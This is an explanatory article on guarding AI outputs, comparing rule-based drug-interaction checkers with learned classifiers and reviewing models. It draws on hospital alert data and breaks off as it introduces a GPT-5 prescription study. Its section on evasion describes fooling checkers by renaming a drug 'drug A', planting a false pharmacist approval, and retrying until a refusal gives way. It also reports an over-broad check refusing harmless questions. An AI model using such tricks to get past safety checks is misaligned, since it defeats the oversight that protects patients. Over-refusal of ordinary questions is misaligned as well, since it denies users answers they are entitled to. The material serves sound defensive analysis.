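# Rule-based checkers and learned judgment for guarding what AI models produce

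## How the two kinds of check work and how to compare them

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, now give advice on medicines, write recipes, plan chemistry experiments and produce software. Some of what they produce is dangerous, so developers put a check between the model and whoever acts on its output. These checks come in two kinds. A rule-based checker is a program outside the model that applies fixed rules or looks items up in a database of hazards or facts that experts compile and update. It always gives the same verdict on the same input. Learned judgment is a safety verdict from a trained system, which may be a separate model or the one that wrote the output.

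A single sentence of medical advice can show how both kinds of check work. Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot about knee pain at night, and the chatbot suggests taking Advil PM with it. Advil PM contains ibuprofen. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists ibuprofen among the medicines that can affect warfarin and make bleeding more likely, and tells patients to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking anything new. The chatbot's suggestion is unsafe, and a working check should block it or add a warning.

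### The four steps of a rule-based checker

The checker first extracts the items, here by finding "warfarin" and "Advil PM" in running text. It then normalises them by replacing whichever name the text uses with the one identifier under which the database lists the item. Next it looks up the pair. Finally, it applies a rule to the result and blocks the output, adds a warning or lets it pass.

Extraction is trivial when a form has one box per drug. Free text is harder, and developers often use a trained model for it. Tran, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Patterns in the Timing of Medication and Supplement Intake*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find medicines in notes that people had typed into a phone app. On a hand-checked sample of 400 notes, the model recognised 95.8% of those that named a medicine. An extractor must also find where each name starts and ends. *Ontology-Based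 Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models* points out that if the extractor runs a substance together with the dosage beside it, any later mapping to codes goes wrong. If it shortens "Advil PM" to "Advil", it keeps the ibuprofen but loses the product's other ingredient, the sedating antihistamine diphenhydramine.

American systems mostly use RxNorm to normalise drug names. This vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine gives unique identifiers to drugs sold in the United States. For example, the library's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* shows several differently formatted names for one naproxen tablet grouped under the number 198013. In *RxMap*, Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026) measured how well fixed rules handle messy input, using 22,624 medication names from a US health survey. Rule-based string matching found the right identifier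 for 85.3% of them. It often failed on misspellings ("BENZONATE"), truncations ("SULFAMET") and brand names. Adding a language model that lists the active ingredients raised the figure to 96.4% but introduced new errors, such as filing cholecalciferol under plain vitamin D.

A model in this step cannot pick the right entry if it is not among the options. In *AskGLP1* (2026), a system that sorts patients' online accounts of weight-loss drugs, a search program proposes ten standard medical terms for each phrase and a language model picks one or none. Human annotators choosing from the same ten terms agreed with the model on 89 of 100 reasons patients gave for taking a drug. Accuracy drops to 81% if cases where the right term was missing from the ten count as errors.

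So a checker with fixed rules in its last two steps often has a trained model in its first two, and it is guaranteed to give the same verdict only when those first steps produce the same identifiers. Such a checker is also slower. The practitioners' note *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* allows a few milliseconds for a typical check in the response path, while Korpela and colleagues' hybrid took about 3.7 seconds per name, though storing earlier results avoids most repeat processing.

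The lookup is quick. DrugBank, the database used in *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients*, holds over 1.3 million interacting pairs and grades each as major, moderate or minor. When it has no entry for a pair, it returns "No interactions found", with a caution that this does not prove there is none. Commercial databases have begun to offer AI systems direct access. Pennic (2026) reported in *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* that the supplier First Databank had released a server for this purpose. An optional database lookup is still a weaker safeguard than a checker that runs on every output, because the model can answer without querying the database.

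The final step is to decide, as a matter of policy, whether a "moderate" grade should trigger a block, a warning or no response. Hospitals, whose ordering systems run such lookups on doctors' prescriptions, have long struggled with this decision.

An error at any step makes the check fail, and the risk is greater for a pair of drugs because both names must be extracted and normalised correctly. The measured rates are 95.8% for extraction and 96.4% for normalisation with a model's help. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate that one drug gets through both steps about 92% of the time and two drugs about 85% of the time. With rules alone doing the normalising, the figure for two drugs falls to about 67%. Common names such as warfarin will get through more often than this, and obscure ones less often. Even a perfect table of interactions can't catch a pair that never reaches it, and these losses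 usually go unreported. Tran and colleagues dropped any term they could not match, which is reasonable in a study of when people take pills. A safety checker that did the same would pass the output as if it had found nothing wrong. It is safer for the checker to stop and ask a person when it can't match a name.

### Three forms of learned judgment

A trained classifier assigns a text a label or a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and train the classifier to tell the two apart. The policy is never part of the input, so the classifier learns an approximation of it from the examples. This is quick and cheap, but developers must retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

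What a learned classifier can catch depends heavily on the examples it was trained on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, on two sorts of violation. On a curated set, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On attacks that plant hidden instructions in the material an AI agent reads, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. A classifier trained on examples of violence and fraud might well have no category for the warfarin suggestion.

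The second form is a language model that takes in a policy and the content to be reviewed, then returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so a developer can change the policy by editing a page of text. For the warfarin case, the policy might forbid advice to combine medicines that raise the risk of bleeding. The reviewer would then have to rely on its training for the facts that Advil PM contains ibuprofen and that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises that risk. Review is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for it. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reviewer.

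Another form of learned judgment is the generating model's own caution, which developers instil in training. OpenAI, for example, teaches its main reasoning models the safety policies directly. The model takes in the user's conversation and returns only its answer, with or without a refusal or a warning, and no separate verdict. In the warfarin example, this caution has already failed by the time there is an output to check. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) records such a failure, in which a model told a patient on ibuprofen that there were "no major interactions" with the proposed SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, although the risk of stomach and intestinal bleeding from that combination is well documented.

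A learned checker can give different verdicts on the same question. A language model produces a probability for each possible next word and then usually draws one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draw favors likely words. Even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the most likely word, its output often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how servers group users' requests into batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, the same request can produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. Occasionally the difference changes which word the model chooses.

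*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this matters for refusals. Four small models each answered 876 harmful requests twenty times, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the outcome (refusal, partial help or full help) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of noise in the model that graded the answers. Outcomes changed most often where the rules are vague. About 89% of requests touching copyright were unstable, while none of those about self-harm were. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the exact rates may not carry over.

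### Coverage, brittleness, evasion and upkeep

Coverage is the share of real hazards that a checker can recognise. A checker that depends on RxNorm identifiers, for example, may have nothing to look up when a chatbot recommends a herbal remedy. Tran and colleagues found no generally accepted equivalent of RxNorm for supplements, which the NHS warns can also affect warfarin. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) notes that even when the extractor correctly finds an ordinary medicine, ambiguity and missing entries in the vocabulary can prevent normalisation.

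A checker is brittle if a harmless change of wording, format or context makes it fail. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a pupil who asks how not to "bomb" a school test and trips a checker that reacts to that one word. Trained classifiers are brittle too, although keyword lists tend to get the blame. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six classifiers on reworded texts with the same meaning, and fewer than 1% of confidently "safe" verdicts flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of confidently "unsafe" ones. This is worrying because a classifier can miss a hazard it had previously detected after an innocent paraphrase.

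Evasion means deliberately shaping a request or an output so that a checker passes it. A user might have the chatbot call warfarin "drug A" throughout so that the extractor finds no drug name. To get past a reviewing model, the user might add a sentence claiming that a pharmacist has already approved the advice. Larsen's results suggest the cruder method of asking again. If a model grants a forbidden request one time in twenty, and the tries are independent, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 40% of the time. A rule-based checker always gives the same answer to the same input, which defeats repetition but also means that a loophole works every time.

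Upkeep is the work of keeping a checker correct as the world changes. On January 2, 2024, the National Library of Medicine discontinued a feature that let software look up drug interactions, and anyone whose checker depended on it had to find another source. Learned judgment needs upkeep too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to retest a reviewing model against human labels whenever its provider updates it, because its verdicts can drift. This drift is easier to overlook than the shutdown of a service.

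### Counting catches and false alarms

Comparing checkers takes three numbers. The catch rate is the share of unsafe outputs that a checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, and it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are unsafe.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. Checker A has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 80 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 safe ones, so its precision is 80 out of 179, or 45%. Checker B catches 95% with a false alarm rate of 5%. That gives 95 catches, 495 false alarms and a precision of 16%. About five in six of B's warnings are wrong, even though it flags only 5% of safe outputs.

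The base rate causes this. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were unsafe, checker A would catch 8 and still raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would drop to 7% with no change in the checker itself. A precision figure from a test set that is half unsafe is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where hazards are rare.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. A checker that passes everything would be 99% accurate on the 10,000 outputs, beating both A (98.8%) and B (95%) even though it would catch nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict when an AI agent is about to do harm.

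Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from A to B adds 15 catches and 396 false alarms, or about 26 false alarms per extra catch. That is worthwhile if each miss might kill someone and each false alarm takes a pharmacist ten seconds to dismiss, but not if users start ignoring warnings or the alarms block useful answers. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, reports a case of blocked answers. When a model-run drug safety check was extended from writing tasks to every kind of task, the system's overall score fell by 13.8 points in a trial on 50 samples, because it began refusing harmless educational questions that happened to mention drugs.

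### Putting two checkers together

A system with two checkers can block an output when either flags it, or only when both do. If the checkers' errors are independent, the rate at which both miss or both flag an output is the product of their individual rates. A misses 20% of unsafe outputs and B misses 5%, so both miss 1%, and blocking on either flag catches 99%. Blocking only when both flag an output catches 76% of unsafe outputs (80% of 95%) but wrongly blocks only 0.05% of safe ones.

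| Rule for blocking | Unsafe outputs caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| B flags | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Either flags | 99 | about 589 | 14% |
| Both flag | 76 | about 5 | 94% |

Developers use both arrangements. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming guide for content moderation, a language model classifies each message and fixed rules can only make the verdict stricter. In the guide's example, the model rates a promotional message as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) applies the same principle to AI systems that revise themselves, so a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval. It also lists failures of the reviewing model that it has no mechanical way to fix, such as ranking a minor fault above a serious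 one.

OpenAI's arrangement for topics such as biology is closer to blocking an output only when both checks flag it. A small, fast classifier with a high catch rate picks out content in the sensitive area, and a slower reviewing model examines only that content. With B as the first stage, the reviewer would examine only 590 of the 10,000 outputs, which is the main advantage of this arrangement. However, the reviewer cannot recover anything the first stage misses.

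All of this arithmetic assumes that the two checkers make errors independently, which is often false. Suppose the 5 unsafe outputs that B misses are all among the 20 that A misses, and A's 99 false alarms are all among B's 495. Blocking an output when either checker flags it then catches 95 unsafe outputs with 495 false alarms, the same as using B alone. Blocking only when both flag it catches 80 with 99 false alarms, the same as using A alone.

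Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Safety-critical systems sometimes ran several separately written versions of a program and took a majority vote, because their designers expected independent teams to make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and found that it did not hold.

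Language models also make overlapping errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A standard formula, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

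The task was reading comprehension and the correlation will differ on other tasks, but the pattern recurs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing chatbot answers amounted to 3.5 effective votes, and that varying the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared errors undermine review. A model that grades others by its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, which inflates grades most for models from the same provider. If a chatbot wrongly says that Advil PM is fine with warfarin, a reviewer from the same family is more likely to approve the answer.

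Pairing a rule-based checker with learned judgment looks more promising, since a table misses a drug pair because nobody entered it, while a model misses it because of how it was trained. The two can still fail together. If one language model both extracts the drug names for the lookup and reviews the advice, any name it misreads will be missing from both checks. A drug too obscure for the database was probably also rare in the training text. The only way to find out how much the errors overlap is to run both checks on the same outputs and count the errors they share. Researchers have done this for source code with language models and static analysers, which are programs that look for flaws in code without running it.

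## Drug interaction alerts in hospital ordering systems

Hospitals have run rule-based checkers on prescriptions since the 1990s, so drug alerts offer the longest record of how such checkers behave in daily use. These checkers were built to catch doctors' errors rather than an AI model's, but they otherwise do the same job as in the warfarin example.

### From order to alert

A doctor using an electronic ordering system picks a drug from a menu, so the software receives an identifier and rarely has to find drug names in free text. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* explains that the software then combines the patient's electronic record with a medication reference database and alerts the doctor to possible harm. It checks the new drug against every drug the patient already takes and retrieves the severity grade of any interacting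 pair it finds. Other rules compare the order with the patient's allergies, age, diagnoses and laboratory results, or with limits on the dose and how the drug is given.

Each database has its own grades. Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, lined up those of three databases that Swiss hospitals and pharmacies use:

| Common level | Lexi-Interact | Pharmavista | MediQ |
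|---|---|---|---|
| High | X: avoid combination | 1: contraindicated; 2: contraindicated as a precaution | 3: high |
| Moderate | D: consider changing therapy; C: monitor | 3: adapt therapy; 4: monitor if there are risk factors | 2: average |
| Low | B: no action needed; A: no known interaction | 5: monitor as a precaution; 6: no action required | 1: low; ?: not yet described |

Most of these grades are instructions, and none gives the probability that a patient will be harmed. The bottom row combines pairs that experts consider harmless with pairs that nobody has described, and a checker that passes both without comment hides the difference.

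The hospital then decides what each grade should trigger. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. A reminder shows a message and lets the prescription through. A warning makes the doctor either change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it. If a pharmacist is online, the reason goes to the pharmacist, who has 30 seconds to object before the system issues the prescription. The doctor can reject the objection by giving another written reason. The mandatory level, often called a hard stop, blocks the prescription until the doctor changes it.

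### Why expert databases disagree

Coumau and colleagues found that the three Swiss databases together listed 2,496 interactions for six oral anticoagulants, the class of blood thinners that includes warfarin. All three databases listed 13.2% of these interactions, while 63.8% appeared in a single database. Lexi-Interact, the largest, contained 77% of the total, and MediQ contained 31%.

The databases also graded the same interactions differently. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13. Of the 275 interactions that at least one database put in its highest band, all three put only 12 there. Converting scales of four, five and six grades to three levels probably created some of these mismatches, but it cannot explain why most interactions were missing from two of the databases.

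Some of the disagreement between databases comes from editorial policy. One database may list every drug in a class, while another lists only those with evidence of an interaction. Lexi-Interact reserves its top grade for life-threatening interactions, while Pharmavista tends to grade an interaction as severe when its mechanism is uncertain. Editors also draw on different mixes of published studies, product labels, unpublished company data and side-effect reports. Often the underlying measurements don't exist. The danger of many combinations depends on how strongly one drug blocks the enzymes that clear the other, and references disagree about that strength. Pharmavista rates dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug, as high risk with anticoagulants, while Lexi-Interact rates it as moderate and MediQ as low.

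Pharmavista leaves out certain pairs of anticoagulants because no sensible doctor would prescribe them together. That is a reasonable way to avoid clutter in a tool for doctors, but a language model might well suggest such a pair, and a checker for AI output built on that database would have no entry for it.

More recent comparisons found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 real prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the databases flagged 1,143 different drug pairs, of which 9.4% appeared in all three and 69.9% in only one. The three databases gave the same severity rating to 39 of the 107 pairs they all flagged. For apixaban, an anticoagulant, taken with diclofenac, a painkiller in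 the same family as ibuprofen, Micromedex rated the interaction major, Drugs.com moderate and Lexicomp minor.

Coverage is thinnest for herbal medicines. Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, interviewed 658 patients at two Vietnamese hospitals. Almost half used herbal medicines, and the study checked their herb-drug combinations in four databases. Only 0.7% of the interactions appeared in all four. The real gap is wider, because several commonly used local plants were in none of the databases and had to be left out of the comparison. Even a complete database would not have solved the problem, because 96% of the herb users had not told their doctors, and a checker can't look up a plant that is missing from the patient's record.

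These studies measure how much the databases disagree, but they cannot show which one is right, because nobody has a complete list of true interactions to compare them with. An entry found in only one database might be a hazard that the others missed or a theoretical concern that their editors sensibly left out. A hospital that combined all three would cover more interactions but also get the false alarms from each. A study that grades language models against one of these databases is partly measuring how well the models' answers match its editors' judgments.

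### The Leapfrog test

Even when a drug interaction is in the database, the ordering system still has to alert the doctor. Since 2009, the Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that large employers founded to press for safer hospitals, has tested whether systems do this. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and ten years of results.

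In Leapfrog's test, a hospital downloads invented patients with diagnoses and laboratory results and enters them into its own live system as if they had been admitted. A clinician then orders drugs for them, some of them dangerous, and records every alert. Experts took almost all the dangerous orders from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The score is the catch rate, the share of these orders that triggered an appropriate alert or block. Each hospital gets a slightly different test and has six hours to complete it, though most finish in two or three.

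A hospital could score 100% by raising an alert on every order. To prevent this, the test includes control orders that should trigger no alert, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them, which is fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. This guards against cheating, but the published score does not include a false alarm rate. Researchers funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warned in their final report, AHRQ (2019), that some hospitals may be getting high scores by over-alerting.

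The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, while the number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812. Participation was voluntary, so the true national average was probably lower. In 2018, hospitals caught 98.4% of drug-allergy errors but only 33.2% of orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. Classen and colleagues divide the checks into basic ones, such as allergies, routes and drug pairs, and advanced ones, which depend on information such as age, diagnosis or laboratory results. Hospitals averaged 85.6% on the basic checks and 46.1% on the advanced ones.

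*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that the databases usually contained the rules for the advanced checks, despite hospitals' weak scores on them. The researchers ran a 2018 version of the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on, and compared the results with those of hospitals that used the same product. They left out two kinds of laboratory check that they could not run on the database alone. Two of the five authors work for Medi-Span's owner, Wolters Kluwer.

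| Type of error | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Average hospital using it, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug pair | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Excessive single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Excessive daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24% to 100%. On orders that could have killed the patient, the database scored 100% and the average hospital 81.2%. Record software explained only about 0.1% of the variation in overall scores, so local decisions are the most likely cause. Hospitals can raise the minimum severity at which an interaction alert appears, change how far a dose must exceed the recommended limit, or turn off warnings for whole classes of drugs. They have reasons for doing so (see the override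 figures below), and the 94% comes from a configuration that no busy ward would tolerate.

Missing patient data is a separate problem. For example, Medi-Span contains rules about drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the part of the record that the rules use. A diagnosis check works only if somebody has entered the right condition in the right field and kept it up to date, whereas an allergy check needs only the order and a list that staff routinely fill in. A checker attached to a public chatbot is at a greater disadvantage because it may have no information about the patient beyond what the user typed.

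Hospitals did better than the database on only one row of the table, wrong-route errors. Medi-Span's editors had excluded some routes as too unlikely to need a rule, the same kind of omission as Pharmavista's missing anticoagulant pairs. Medi-Span is now adding those routes. Many hospitals remove the dangerous option from the menu instead of relying on an alert. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can kill if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine, so some hospitals let doctors order it only for injection or infusion into a vein. This kind of allow-list, a list of the only permitted choices, doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning.

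Scores have improved since 2018. Co and colleagues report recent overall scores of about 75%, though hospitals still score lower on the advanced checks. Leapfrog has dropped allergy checks from the test because hospitals do so well on them. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met its ordering standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?* put the 2024 figure at about 88%, with nearly 3,000 hospitals tested.

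The 90% is easy to misread because a hospital can meet the current standard while missing two in five of the test's common, serious errors. According to The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the standard requires a hospital to enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer and get alerts on at least 60% of those errors. Large differences also persist between hospitals with the same tools. In the 2024 test, the 16 hospitals in one group shared the same record software and drug database but scored from 26% to 89%, according to Co and colleagues.

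### Evidence that the checks prevent harm

The best-known evidence comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. According to the Leapfrog factsheet, serious medication errors there fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, after doctors began ordering by computer. A later study by the same research group found a fall of 88%. At LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, harm from antibiotics and related drugs fell by 70% after software began advising on those prescriptions. These studies date from the late 1990s and come from individual hospitals. In Boston, computer ordering also replaced handwriting and free-form orders with structured ones, so the alerts account for only part of the improvement.

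A 2013 study linked hospitals' Leapfrog scores to patients' outcomes. Classen and colleagues report that hospitals scoring five percentage points higher had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, which Co and colleagues express as a relative reduction of 43%. This suggests the test measures something real, but the alerts alone can't account for the difference. The average score rose by almost 12 points between 2009 and 2018, and if each five points removed 43% of the injuries, about three quarters of them should have disappeared. Nobody reports a fall of that size, and Classen and colleagues describe medication safety problems as still unacceptably common. Hospitals that configure their alerts carefully are probably also careful in other ways that prevent injuries.

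Harm is also hard to count. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) cites an estimate that staff formally report only 10% to 20% of medication errors. Ordering systems with built-in checks very likely prevent some injuries, but it remains uncertain how many of those the alerts prevent in a typical hospital today, as opposed to in a few pioneering hospitals in the 1990s.

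### Overrides and alert fatigue

To override an alert is to dismiss it and proceed. Articles about drug alerts often state that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of them. Both *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* and *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* take that range from a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues. The review gathered results from older studies of different systems, so the range describes software that is now at least twenty years old.

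Override rates are no better in newer studies. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* lists later studies with rates of 53.6%, 87.6% and 93%. The highest newer rate, 98.9%, comes from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). It examined all the drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023, which totaled 101,492 alerts for 9,111 patients.

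A high override rate can result from imprecise alerts rather than careless doctors. If doctors dismissed every false alarm and obeyed every correct alert, the override rate would be one minus the precision. Much of what Masud and colleagues found fits this explanation. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest fired because the new drug belonged to the same class as the listed one or to a related allergen group. For example, an order for codeine would trigger an alert if the patient had a recorded reaction to morphine. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert.

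Masud and colleagues suggest that software could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts because these patients apparently tolerate the drug. The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after someone had recorded the allergy. In the other 18% of alerts, the patient had previously received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and one of those doses might have caused the reaction. Even the 52% figure is based on records that patients received the drug, without a check of how they fared afterwards.

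In other results from the same hospital, overrides look more like habit. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest, and they overrode exact matches as often as distant ones. Doctors told the researchers that they expect false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past them. This is called alert fatigue, in which warnings take up so much time and attention that people dismiss the important ones along with the trivial. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of drug injury.

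Allergy checks do best on the Leapfrog test but extremely poorly in use. The test measures the share of dangerous orders that the checks catch, while ward staff experience their precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision is low when dangerous orders are rare.

The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their quality. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them at a single point in time, so it cannot establish that the extra alerts caused the difference.

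Hospitals keep adding alerts partly because the people who commission them are not the people who see them. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the people who govern alerts said that safety leaders worried most about an alert failing to fire. Clinicians complained of false alarms and said they had stopped trusting the alerts. After an accident, a missed hazard can be traced to a missing rule, so leaving out an alert carries more risk of blame than adding one.

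### What a hard stop changes

The Shanghai hospital's records show that an alert's effect depends heavily on its form. The hospital's system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024, or 4.8% of the total. Tang and colleagues counted how many of the flagged prescriptions the hospital never issued.

| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
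| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

A reminder that stops one prescription in a hundred is barely a check. But comparing the alert levels overstates their effect, because the hospital did not assign them at random. Pharmacists had put most alerts about dose and quantity at the warning level, and doctors may readily accept corrections of that kind. They had moved alerts that a drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis down to reminders, and doctors went ahead with 98% of those prescriptions. The 96.9% figure mostly reflects the fact that hard stops are designed to block prescriptions, so it is little evidence of whether the doctors agreed.

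It also doesn't show that the stopped prescriptions were dangerous, because Tang and colleagues had no independent judgment of which flags were correct and did not follow what happened to patients. A hard stop with poor precision would block good treatment as well as bad. This matters for checkers on AI output, which often block an answer and give the user no way to override them. Blocking this way avoids alert fatigue, but every false alarm deprives the user of a useful answer.

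The sensible response is to save hard stops for a few well-established dangers and show much less of everything else. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* mentions two lists researchers have drawn up for this purpose, one of 15 severe interactions and another of seven common ones. It also mentions a Nordic database whose grades let a hospital set a threshold for automatic warnings. A short list deliberately leaves out some interactions, and the databases are a poor guide to which ones to include, since all three in the Emirati comparison agreed on a "major" grade for only ten pairs.

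### How rules go wrong after deployment

A rule can fail without anyone changing it, as happened with the Shanghai hospital's rule for mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies. The recommended dose is one spray per nostril for children aged 3 to 11 and two per nostril for adults. The ordering software filled in "2" by default, for two sprays per nostril, but the checker treated it as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child. Doctors who left the default in place for a child prescribed double the recommended dose, and the checker passed nearly all of these orders.

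In the first three months of 2024, the rule flagged between two and four mometasone doses a month, which looked like good prescribing. Pharmacists worked out the mismatch between the two programs and revised the rule on April 15, and in May it flagged 3,022 doses. Each program was consistent by its own definition, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

A rule can also start to fail when the practices around it change. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, excluding those for drug pairs and allergies. One alert told staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but technicians found no logical error or recent software change.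 The rise came around the time the hospital ended universal masking after COVID-19, which changed the practice that the rule assumed.

Other alerts fired at the wrong moment or relied on the wrong field. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment whenever the patient's problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the current admission. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time. Another fired when doctors opened the list of a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it, and it produced about 300,000 overrides in six months. Of roughly 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff, 11 caused nearly half of all overrides, so a hospital can greatly reduce overrides by fixing a few alerts.

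The Mayo Clinic, which has resources few other hospitals have, needed a team of five to find those 11. The team included a doctor, a nurse and software analysts, and met every two weeks. It took its findings to a standing panel of more than thirty experts and convened separate groups of technicians and clinicians when the panel could not explain an alert.

This local work is in addition to what the publishers do. Coumau and colleagues report that Lexi-Interact's editors continually review new drug approvals, revised product labels and the medical literature, and that a team of physicians and pharmacists regularly updates Pharmavista. All three Swiss databases require a paid subscription. The cost and staffing of the editing are much harder to establish than its coverage, so nobody can yet say whether maintaining such a database is cheaper than retraining and retesting a learned checker.

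Repeating the Leapfrog test takes comparatively little time, about two or three hours. Co and colleagues want every hospital to take it at least once a year. They recommend testing AI tools for ordering drugs in a similar way, perhaps more often, because the tools' behavior can shift as local data changes.

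## Language models reviewing prescriptions

Unlike an interaction database, a language model has no fixed list of drug pairs, and it can process a patient's whole medical record. It might therefore catch hazards that the database misses and omit warnings that don't matter for that patient. Tests since 2025 support the first possibility better than the second.

### GPT-5 in intensive care

In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) collected the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish hospital on one day in September 2025. That month, they gave each list to OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They then looked up its alerts in UpToDate's interaction checker, a commercial tool that uses the same letter grades as Lexi-Interact.

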